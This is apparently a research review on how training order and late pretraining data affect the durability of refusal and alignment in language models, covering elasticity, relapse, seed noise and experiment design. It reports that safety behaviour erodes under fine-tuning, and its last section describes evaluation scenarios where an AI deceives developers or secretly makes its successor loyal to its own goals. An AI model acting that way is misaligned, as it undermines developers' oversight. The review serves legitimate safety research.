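To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analyse a much simpler network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another. They assume that all the tasks can be broken down into the same set of independent features. For each feature, the network has one weight $a_i$ in one layer and another, $b_i$, in the other, and it needs their product to equal a target $s_i$. Its loss on a task is then

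$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (a_i b_i - s_i)^2$$

where the sum covers only the features that occur in the task's inputs. The features come in three kinds, shown here with invented targets.

| Kind of feature | Pretraining | Post-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant: every task needs the same value | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Inconsistent: tasks need different values | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Specialised: occurs only in the skill's data | Absent | 2 | Absent |

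A network of this type that starts with tiny weights learns the strongest features first. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't contain the specialised feature, so the network doesn't learn it from that text. If the skill's data makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of pretraining and the feature has strength $\beta$ in that data, the feature's effective strength is $\alpha\beta$. If $\beta$ is large, a small fraction can be enough for the network to learn the feature.

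Post-training can't create a missing feature. Gradient descent changes $a_i$ in proportion to $-b_i(a_i b_i - s_i)$ and $b_i$ in proportion to $-a_i(a_i b_i - s_i)$, so if both weights are zero, neither changes, however large the error is. A network without early exposure can therefore improve at the skill only by adjusting the inconsistent feature. In a real network, the weights would be close to zero instead of exactly zero, so the missing feature would grow, but slowly at first.

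Later fine-tuning undoes that adjustment because the new task requires a different value for the inconsistent feature. It doesn't change the specialised feature's weights, which receive no gradient because the new data doesn't contain that feature.

Suppose that early exposure makes the network learn the specialised feature instead of the inconsistent one, as in the published analysis. The table lists the values of the invariant, inconsistent and specialised features, in that order.

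| Stage | Without early exposure | Loss on the skill | With early exposure | Loss on the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After post-training | 5, 2, 0 | 4 | 5, 0, 2 | 4 |
| After fine-tuning | 5, 1, 0 | 5 | 5, 0, 2 | 4 |

The two networks perform the skill equally well after post-training, but only the one without early exposure gets worse at it during fine-tuning on a new task. That network encoded the skill in a feature that the new task also used.

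The equal starting losses come from the numbers in this example. The formal theorem doesn't imply them, because it covers only how much the loss rises during fine-tuning. Under its assumptions, the network with early exposure can forget less and still finish with a higher loss. If the inconsistent feature needs a value of 4 for the skill and 1 for the other tasks, and the specialised feature has a value of 1, the loss rises from 1 to 10 without early exposure and stays at 16 with it.

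The published assumptions also contradict each other. Two of them together imply that the specialised feature is less than half as strong as the inconsistent one in the skill's data. A third requires a mixture of pretraining and skill data in which the specialised feature is the stronger of the two, but no such mixture exists. If the network with early exposure learned both features instead, its loss in the first example would rise from 0 to 1, the same increase as in the other network. The theory therefore usefully illustrates how two models could store the same skill differently, but it doesn't explain why the losses in the experiments were nearly equal after post-training.

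### Why did early safety text wash out?

Early exposure helped with music and instructions, but early safety text lost most or all of its protective effect in the test of how data order affects refusal. The most obvious difference is that Feng and colleagues mixed the skill's data into pretraining, while Lu and colleagues followed the safety text with a long block of only web text.

The early data also related differently to the post-training data. The music models trained on the same collection of text in both stages, so post-training could build directly on what they had already learned. Lu and colleagues' models learned to refuse from SFT examples that were separate from the safety text.

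The result may also depend on how the researchers measured it. The branch trained on safety text first might still have assigned higher probabilities to refusals, or to the safety text itself, without refusing more often. Lu and colleagues don't report these probabilities for that branch.

Taken literally, the two-layer theory implies that the protection from safety text should survive the web window, as long as web text contains none of the specialised features that the safety text taught. The protection largely disappeared, which suggests that refusal depends on features web text also uses, or that the theory leaves out something important about larger networks. A direct test would give models the same amount of music text in an early block, in a late block or spread throughout pretraining, followed by identical post-training and fine-tuning.

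### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general dependence on earlier training, which they call elasticity. They argue that further fine-tuning tends to pull an aligned model back towards its pretraining distribution, the kind of text it learned to produce in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. A good predictor gives probable tokens short codes: a token with probability 1/2 needs one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 needs three. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so to keep the total length down it has to favour the patterns in its largest data sets. When a small new data set disturbs the model, the compression of each older data set gets worse by an amount inversely related to that data set's size. Roughly,

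$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}|\;\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of a data set and $\Delta$ is how far the model moves away from it. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model would move about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less.

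Ji and colleagues say the main theoretical limitation of the derivation is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. A more important limitation for path dependence is that the theorem treats the model as if it had compressed all the data sets together, so the order of training doesn't affect its predictions. Elasticity therefore can't explain the result of the order test on refusal.

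Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on three equal portions of a data set, saved a checkpoint after each, and collected answers from the checkpoints. For each pair of checkpoints, they then trained the earlier one on the later one's answers (forward alignment) and the later one on the earlier one's answers (inverse alignment). Across three Llama models, three data sets and three pairs of checkpoints, the training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.0961. However, the two directions used different answers as training data, and those from the earlier checkpoint may simply have been easier to predict.

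In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either safe answers or favourable film reviews. They then trained the models on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

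These models had different scores before the reverse training, so the experiment doesn't test for a hidden imprint. The finding about pretraining is also the opposite of Lu and colleagues' result, in which the web branch kept more refusal when it started from a later checkpoint. The two experiments aren't closely comparable, because Lu and colleagues used preference data unrelated to safety, whereas Ji and colleagues trained directly against the earlier behaviour. Still, more pretraining doesn't seem to make aligned behaviour more fragile in every setting.

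Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026) tested the idea with harmless fine-tuning data. They selected 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, in three ways: those with the largest gradients, a random sample, and those with gradients close to the median. They measured how far the fine-tuned model's predictions were from those of the pretrained model and the aligned model, and how many harmful requests succeeded.

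| Model | Examples used | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

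Before fine-tuning, 2.1 per cent of harmful requests succeeded with Qwen and 3.2 per cent with Llama. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and left both models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity would suggest. But Llama remained much closer to its aligned version. Each fine-tuning run used the same number of examples, so data-set size can't explain the differences between rows. Many of the damaging examples had very short answers, whereas an aligned model would normally write at length, so part of the drift may be a change in answer style.

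### Does earlier alignment speed up re-alignment?

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) predicted that a model that had returned to its original behaviour after fine-tuning would keep a trace of that fine-tuning, which would make it learn the fine-tuned behaviour faster a second time. If elasticity were the only effect, little trace should remain.

Their reasoning starts from the difference between how often a model refuses and which refusals it gives. Take the simplest case, in which an answer is a single token and training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others. Let $S$ be the probability of refusing. Let $r_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ when the model refuses, $c_i$ its probability when the model complies, and $p_i$ its share of the training data. One small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the refusal rate by approximately

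$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (r_i-c_i)\,p_i \;-\; S\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i c_i^2\right]$$

Huang and colleagues call the first sum the driving force because it depends on the training data. The other two terms form the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers. This force pushes harder against refusal when the model's refusals are concentrated on a few wordings.

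Suppose models C and D both refuse half the time, and each has two ways to refuse and two ways to comply. Model C uses its two refusals equally often, while model D uses one of them in nine out of ten refusals. Both models use the two ways of complying equally often. If further training consists entirely of the refusal that model D uses more, the formula gives an increase in refusal rate of 0.125η for model C and 0.185η for model D. Model D's refusal rate therefore rises about one and a half times as fast, although both models started at 50 per cent.

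Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training base models towards a behaviour for different lengths of time and then training them away from it. They stopped when the score was within half a percentage point of its original value for safety and sentiment, and within 3 points for a test of misaligned answers. Then they trained the models on the original behaviour again. Models with more initial training relearned it faster on all the tasks and across three random seeds.

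The trace was also measurable before relearning. The next table shows the average per-token log-probability that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the original safe answers once its safety rate had returned to the starting level.

| Steps of initial safety training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | −1.376 | −1.392 | −1.371 |
| 128 | −1.152 | −1.151 | −1.141 |
| 256 | −1.103 | −1.122 | −1.093 |
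| 512 | −1.064 | −1.085 | −1.067 |
| 1,024 | −1.041 | −1.051 | −1.039 |

For the first seed, the typical probability of a token in those answers rose from about 25 to 35 per cent, though the model gave safe answers no more often than before. The results for misaligned answers were noisier, but the probability also stayed above the original model's. Huang and colleagues consider this compatible with elasticity, but argue that a pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain a difference that depends on how long the earlier training lasted.

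This is good evidence that models with equal behavioural scores can still differ in ways that affect later learning. It also shows that a more sensitive test can sometimes detect the difference. But the earlier training here was fine-tuning, and the theory's assumptions don't cover pretraining. Models with more initial training may also have needed more reverse training to return to the same score, so the two amounts may have varied together. The practical worry also applies to a model that has learned misaligned behaviour and then been corrected, since it could relapse after a small amount of bad data.

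Another of their tests is closer to the refusal experiment. They taught models to refuse the same harmful prompts with a single fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary written refusals, or refusals in ten different styles. After training on unrelated instructions, the models with less varied refusals lost safety faster, even when compared at equal safety rates. This fits the idea that how a model learned to refuse affects how long the refusal lasts. However, the models with narrower data also had lower safety rates to begin with, and the researchers varied the refusal training, which Lu and colleagues kept the same.

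### Do longer periods of identical training remove the difference?

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, September 2026) tested whether the effects of different training histories disappear when image classifiers later receive identical training for a long time. This small study, a single-author preprint, used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

Each pair of networks started with identical weights. One network trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, while the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order and with the same settings. The researcher counted a pair as matched if both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Within 10,000 training updates, 16 of the 20 pairs met this standard.

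Mutlu compared the networks' internal activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent a set of images. The internal difference score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so 0 means perfect agreement.

| Test | Pairs | Average internal difference | Images the two networks classified differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, when accuracy first matched | 16 | 0.139 | 3.06% |
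| Main test, after 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.153 | 2.74% |
| Longer test, after 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 | 2.93% |
| Upright and rotated digits, when accuracy first matched | 5 | 0.162 | 3.17% |

The longer test ran for the equivalent of about 128 passes through the shared training images, and the internal difference showed no sign of fading. It rose in four of the five pairs, but with so few pairs that could be due to chance. In the test with rotated digits, both networks saw all ten digits at every stage and differed only in whether they saw upright or rotated images first. The effect therefore doesn't depend on learning separate sets of digits.

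The networks also behaved differently despite their similar accuracy. After 10,000 shared updates, they misclassified about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent of test images on average. If they disagreed on 2.74 per cent, they must mostly have made different mistakes. Comparing their answers image by image was enough to reveal this, without further training.

Mutlu came closest to testing whether the networks responded differently to new training by freezing them and training a new output layer on their activations. With 50 examples per digit, the networks that had started with digits 0 to 4 did better by 0.58 percentage points. With 500 examples, the advantage shrank to 0.09 points, too small to matter. The two training histories had left nearly the same information available, though perhaps in forms that were slightly easier or harder to learn from.

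The main gap in the evidence is that Mutlu doesn't report a noise floor, meaning the internal difference between two networks that learn the digits in the same order but see the individual images in a different random sequence. That difference would also be above 0, and if it were close to 0.139, the order of the tasks would explain little. Testing for the kind of path dependence that matters for post-training would also require adding a stage to the comparison, in which both networks in every pair learn a new task with all their weights free to change.

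## How could one tell path dependence from noise?

Training runs with identical data and settings rarely give quite the same results. A difference between branches is evidence of path dependence only if it exceeds the noise floor, the amount by which repeated runs of one recipe differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared recipes as if that amount were zero. Repeating a recipe with new seeds showed that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that the usual error bars reflect.

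An imprint requires that branches score equally before the update and differ afterwards. The gap must also depend on the earlier data, so that it reappears when someone trains fresh branches on the same kinds of text. Lu and colleagues have good evidence of a difference after the update, but weaker evidence that the branches started equal and that the gap would reappear with new windows.

### Were the branches equal after SFT?

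After SFT, the safety branch's refusal rate was 1.3 points below the web branch's. Lu and colleagues compared the two averages with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both branches vary equally between repetitions. They got p = 0.069, meaning that if the true averages were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100. Because p is above the usual 0.05 threshold, they call the branches statistically indistinguishable.

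But here too, a non-significant difference doesn't show that the branches are equal. The measured gap had to reach about 1.5 points to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real difference of one point. With fewer repetitions, a non-significant result would have been even more likely, even if the real difference were the same.

The p-values for the other four branches against the safety branch ranged from 0.071 to 0.456. Lu and colleagues also ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the six averages differ by more than the variation within branches would suggest. After SFT, it gave F = 3.3. With six branches and three repetitions each (5 and 12 degrees of freedom), p is about 0.04. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the six branches were not all equal after SFT, although they were close.

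Equivalence testing is a better way to support a claim of equality. Experimenters first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true difference is $\delta$ or more, and one against the possibility that it is $-\delta$ or less. If $d$ is the measured difference and $SE$ its standard error, they can claim equivalence at the 5 per cent level when

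$$-\delta < d - t_{0.95}\,SE \quad\text{and}\quad d + t_{0.95}\,SE < \delta$$

where $t_{0.95}$ is the value that a t-distributed quantity exceeds 5 per cent of the time. In other words, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval has to lie within the margin. An experiment with too few repetitions now fails the test, because its interval is too wide.

Mutlu used this method on the digit classifiers, with a margin of 0.5 percentage points. When the new output layers were trained on 500 examples per digit, the interval for the accuracy difference ran from −0.04 to 0.22 points, inside the margin.

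Lu and colleagues don't report an equivalence test, but their figures are enough for a rough one. A difference of 1.3 points with p = 0.069 implies a 90 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 2.4 points. The next table adds two other measures, whose published spreads were measured after DPO.

| Measure | Web minus safety | Approximate 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? | Within 2.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
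| Refusal, after SFT | 1.3 | 0.2 to 2.4 | No | Yes |
| Average of four capability tests, after DPO | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 | No | Yes |
| Instruction following, after DPO | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.2 | No | No |

The measured difference between the branches was smallest in instruction following, but this is the weakest evidence that they are equal, because that score varied so much between repetitions. The branches almost certainly differ in their capability scores, but by so little that most developers wouldn't care.

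None of the three supports equality within one point. A margin of 2.5 points would support it for refusal, but the margin should be fixed before seeing the interval. Estimating how much of the later gap the starting difference could explain is more useful. The safety branch started with slightly less refusal to lose. The web branch lost 36 per cent of its starting refusal, or 32.2 points. At the same rate, the safety branch would have lost 31.7 points, so the starting difference accounts for half a point of the 8.2 points of protection. Even a true starting difference of 2.4 points would account for less than one point.

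### Was the gap after the update due to chance?

After DPO, the same t-test on the web and safety branches' refusal rates gave p = 0.002, and F rose to 16.4. Comparing the two p-values doesn't test whether the gap grew, even though the first was above 0.05 and the second far below it. Protection measures the change directly, because it subtracts each branch's starting rate. The intervals below use the published averages and standard deviations over three repetitions.

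| Model and further training | Protection | Standard deviation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 8.2 | 0.9 | 6.0 to 10.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO on Chatbot Arena | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, GRPO on common divisors | 10.8 | 1.0 | 8.3 to 13.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, GRPO on Countdown | 7.7 | 3.4 | −0.7 to 16.1 |
| Pythia-1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 14.8 | 1.5 | 11.1 to 18.5 |

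Four of the five intervals exclude zero, and Countdown's barely includes it. With only three repetitions, the intervals depend heavily on the assumption that the results are normally distributed, but it would be hard to explain all five results together by chance variation in SFT and DPO.

The evidence about the other kinds of text is less direct, because it compares final refusal rates rather than erosion and so includes any difference the branches started with. After DPO, the safety branch's lead over the filtered-web, normative and mathematics branches had p-values between 0.012 and 0.018. It remains significant after Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for running several tests at once.

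### What the three repetitions leave out

All the tests so far measure random variation in only part of the training. Lu and colleagues used seeds 42, 43 and 44 for SFT, DPO and evaluation. They don't report repeating a 500-million-token final window with a different seed, so the three repetitions within each branch, web or safety, apparently started from the same weights. They describe the experiment with a single pass through the safety text as an independent rerun, but don't say whether they retrained the other windows for it or only repeated the later stages.

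If the web window happened to present its documents in an order that left refusal unusually fragile, all three repetitions would share that fragility and agree closely with one another. Their agreement would show that this particular checkpoint loses a lot of refusal, but not that web text generally has that effect.

To separate the two kinds of chance, suppose experimenters train $k$ separate windows for each of two kinds of text, and repeat post-training with $m$ seeds from each window. Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation in refusal erosion between windows of the same kind, and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation between post-training seeds. If these vary independently and by the same amount for both kinds of text, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

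$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar E_A - \bar E_B) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{km}\right)$$

More post-training seeds reduce only the second term. As an invented example, let $\sigma_w$ be 3 points and $\sigma_s$ be 1 point.

| Windows per kind of text | Post-training seeds per window | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 3 | 1.9 points |
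| 15 | 1 | 1.2 points |

With one window and three seeds, a gap of 8.2 points would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero, which isn't quite convincing. Counting only the variation between seeds would give a standard error of 0.8 points and make the same gap look overwhelming. If $\sigma_w$ were 1 point instead of 3, the true standard error would be 1.6 points, and the gap would be convincing. The three seeds can't show which case applies, because they contain no information about $\sigma_w$.

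The same problem arose with BERT, an older kind of language model. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds, trained each copy several times to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and measured gender bias in the results. The average bias score was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between pretraining seeds. When results were drawn in random groups of five, regardless of pretraining seed, the standard deviation of the group averages was only 0.05. Treating all the runs as interchangeable therefore made the average look about twice as precise as it was.

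### Do separately trained windows agree?

Lu and colleagues may not have repeated their main windows, but they ran other windows with safety text at the end. In each comparison where the window was large enough to expect an effect, the branch that ended on safety text lost less of its refusal behavior.

| Comparison | Windows that differ from the main experiment's | Advantage of finishing on safety text |
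|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | | 8.2 points |
| One pass through the safety text | A shorter safety window | 8.3 points |
| 50-million-token windows | Much smaller windows | Clearly positive |
| Order test | Both branches, each with two windows in sequence | 15.0 points |
| Pythia-1B | Both branches, on another model | 14.8 points |

If each comparison were an independent coin toss, all five would favour safety text about once in 32 tries. But they aren't fully independent, because the single-pass window used the same documents as the main one, possibly in the same order, and its comparison may have reused the main web window. The order test and the Pythia run are better checks because both sides of each comparison were new.

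The average gap across the main experiment, the order test and the Pythia run is 12.7 points. If the last pretraining text had no real effect and the three gaps came from chance alone, $\sigma_w$ would have to be nearly 8 points for this average to be within two standard errors of zero. This calculation is rough, because the order test compares two sequences containing the same text and Pythia is a different model. Still, the variation between windows would have to be very large for chance to explain all three results.

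If an unlucky window of web data had made the web branch unusually fragile, most of the other branches in the main experiment should have looked protected by comparison, but the filtered-web, normative and mathematics branches did not. The pattern across experiments therefore makes it unlikely that the safety branch's advantage was due to chance in a single run.

Claims about the other kinds of text are less secure, because each depends on a single window. The partial protection from synthetic educational text might disappear with a different sample of documents. The normative text might protect refusal slightly on average but have had an unlucky run. The conclusion that the last text matters has much better support than any ranking of the six kinds.

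### How much do language models vary between runs?

The size of $\sigma_w$ for refusal erosion is still unknown, but other studies suggest plausible values. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) has the closest set-up. It started from a 1.6-billion-parameter model 90 per cent of the way through 160 billion tokens of pretraining, and completed the run three times with different documents of the same kind. The average scores on ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 per cent, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On individual tests, the standard deviation was up to 0.9 points.

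This suggests that the exact choice of documents near the end of pretraining barely affects general ability. But such scores can miss an imprint, and none of the three models went through SFT or DPO.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes hidden differences between models caused by chance alone. The researchers pretrained models with 266 seeds and fine-tuned each from the checkpoint where its loss on held-out text was within 0.005 of 0.960. Some then generalised much better than others. To separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, they fine-tuned models from 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds ten times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6 per cent of the variation in the outcome, and for 89.9 per cent in a smaller test with seven pretraining seeds and fourteen fine-tuning seeds.

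The seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data. When the researchers recombined these for ten seeds, the outcome depended on the pairing, and neither a "good" set of initial weights nor a "good" data order reliably produced a good model in a new pairing. If random details can produce such hidden differences, a gap between one web window and one safety window may not be due to their content.

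Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant measurements for refusal in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 25 data mixtures, with three seeds per mixture, and ran the same safety training on each model with two different seeds. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse disguised harmful requests.

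| Source of variation between models | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Particular pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data mattered most, according to the central estimate, but the pretraining run mattered more than the post-training seed. Lu and colleagues are known to have run repeats only for the post-training seed. Using a single model's rate to estimate the average for its data mixture gave a standard error of 3.4 points. Averaging one model from each of three pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two mixtures using one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23 per cent of cases.

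If final windows varied as much as these whole pretraining runs, the standard error in the main refusal experiment would be about 4 points, close to the figure in the invented example. The true figure is probably smaller, because the models in this study had separate starting weights and trained on 100 billion tokens each, while the web and safety branches shared all but the last 1 per cent of pretraining. Subtracting each branch's refusal rate after SFT may also remove some of the variation.

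But noise may not be negligible even when runs share their starting weights, because data order alone can cause a lot of variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small groups of 300-million-parameter models from scratch. The standard deviation in loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and data order varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that varying only the initial weights of 1.3-billion-parameter models also produced large differences in benchmark accuracy.

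Even the same seed may not give the same model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed but different hardware and software. The new models' refusal patterns were only slightly closer to the original's than the pattern of a model trained with another seed. Small numerical differences during computation apparently made the runs diverge.

Averages tend to be more stable than individual results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. With only one window per kind of text, researchers could not recognise such an outlier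 from its refusal results, although the loss curve might give a warning.

A change in training can also have a steadier effect on the average score across benchmarks than on a single benchmark. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested three-billion-parameter models that had first trained on an artificial language. Across three seeds, this first stage raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. The normative branch's mixed results across the refusal benchmarks could easily be variation of this kind.

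A small spread can also mislead. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong score varies most when the model succeeds about half the time, so a benchmark near chance or near a perfect score will look stable whether or not the model is. The same applies to refusal rates near 90 per cent after SFT, though the safety branch still lost less in log-odds.

The choice of post-training seed alone can have large effects. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions complied with between 73 and 82 per cent of unsafe requests, depending on the seed, which was the most extreme case among the models tested. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three versions of refusal training on an eight-billion-parameter model.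 The seeds differed by at most 4.1 points in refusals of political requests and 8.0 points in needless refusals. The runs in the main refusal experiment varied much less under DPO, with standard deviations in erosion of 0.8 points for the web branch and 0.1 for the safety branch.

The last source of noise is the test itself. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that maths scores varied by 5 to 15 points when the same model sampled new answers to small sets of questions. Refusal tests with hundreds of prompts and greedy decoding should be steadier, but they still vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5 to 12 per cent of prompts switched between refusal and compliance across repeated runs with greedy decoding, though some of those switches were errors by the automatic judge. If 20 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest switched at random, the refusal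 rate would typically change by about 2 points, far less than the 16-point gap on that benchmark.

### A decisive experiment

A stronger experiment would train a separate copy of the same 49-billion-token checkpoint on each window of data, with at least five windows each of web text, safety text and synthetic educational text. At 500 million tokens each, fifteen windows would take 7.5 billion tokens, about 15 per cent of what the checkpoint had already been trained on. Every resulting model would then go through the same SFT and DPO. One post-training seed per window would be nearly as good as three if $\sigma_w$ is much larger than $\sigma_s$, but a second seed for some windows would let experimenters estimate both.

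The windows should differ in their documents as well as their order. This is easy for web text, since the 16.7 billion tokens would fill 33 separate windows. The safety corpus has only 219 million unique tokens, so full-sized windows would have to reuse the same documents in a new order. Experimenters could instead divide it into four separate windows of 50 million tokens, a size at which Lu and colleagues still found a clear effect. A safety corpus from entirely new sources would be better still, because it would test whether the result holds beyond this collection.

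Comparing pairs of windows with the same kind of text would give the noise floor, which is how much erosion varies when the kind of text stays the same. Five web windows make ten such pairs. The experimenters should average the seeds within each window before comparing, so that each window counts once. They could then use a permutation test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. There are 252 ways to divide ten windows into two groups of five. If all five safety windows lost less refusal than all five web windows, only two of those divisions would be as extreme, counting both directions, so p would be 2/252, or about 0.008. With three windows of each kind, the lowest possible p would be 0.1, however large the gap.

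Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, suggest a way to estimate noise with less compute before doing so many runs. They trained one-billion-parameter models with ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints late in a single run, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Experimenters could therefore apply SFT and DPO to several checkpoints from late in one window. If erosion differed widely between them, more windows would be essential. But Heineman and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not responses to post-training, so a small spread wouldn't justify using only one window.

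Before training, the team should publish the main outcome and how close scores must be to count as equal. The main outcome might be average protection across the three refusal benchmarks after DPO on UltraFeedback, and the margin might be 2 points for refusal after SFT. Capability and instruction following should have separate margins, on tests where the models score well above chance. Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions, and how they would interpret each result, before running their experiments. The team should also report every window, including any that fail to match after SFT, since dropping them afterwards could make the remaining gap look cleaner than it is.

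The order test needs the same repetition, with several branches trained on web text then safety text, several on the reverse order, and several on web text in both positions as a baseline. Each branch's SFT checkpoint should also get at least one other kind of update, such as GRPO on arithmetic. The branches should continue to a further stage after DPO to see how long any difference lasts. Recording the probability of refusal on each prompt would help to reveal differences between branches that give the same answers.

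Several results would count against the claim. If the safety and web windows differed by more than the margin after SFT, the effect would be visible in ordinary scores, so it wouldn't be an imprint. If safety text protected refusal equally well in either position, exposure to the text would explain the protection regardless of order. If a gap appeared under DPO but under no other update, that would suggest a quirk of that preference data. If new safety sources gave no protection, the original result would be specific to one corpus.

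The strongest evidence against the data explanation would be two web windows differing from each other as much as a web window differs from a safety window. Post-training would still be path-dependent, but the response would depend on random details of the path, so reporting what a model trained on last would be of little use to the next team.

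## Do the effects of late pretraining data survive post-training in larger models?

Researchers have also varied the late pretraining data of models much larger than those in the main refusal experiment. Most of them asked whether the effect was still visible after post-training. In models with 6.9 billion and 120 billion parameters, several visible effects survived, but post-training shrank or erased others. There is much less evidence about hidden differences, where models with equal scores diverge later. One comparison in the 6.9B models was suggestive, and one in the 120B models was mostly negative.

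### Documents about how AI behaves

A model that learns to act as an AI assistant may draw on what its training data says about AI. If that data includes many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown, the model might behave the same way, making the accounts self-fulfilling. In early 2026, alignment researchers tested this idea by pretraining 6.9B-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtraining them on another 50 billion. They also trained some of the models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. A document is "aligned" if the system does what its developers would want and "misaligned" if it doesn't.

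The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the worse answer, so a model that guesses scores about 50 per cent. The researchers took 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI risk, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook that the researchers kept out of the documents.

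Some models were trained on the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, and others only during midtraining. A third group was trained on them after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens split evenly between the synthetic documents and repeated midtraining text. The second and third groups used the same 500 million tokens of documents, about a tenth as many as the first group. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on the Olmo 3 recipe.

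| Synthetic documents | Article questions, before SFT | Article questions, after DPO | Textbook questions, before SFT | Textbook questions, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Aligned, extra billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 12.6% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 19.0% |
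| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 59.8% | 37.9% |
| Misaligned, extra billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% | 67.9% | 39.0% |

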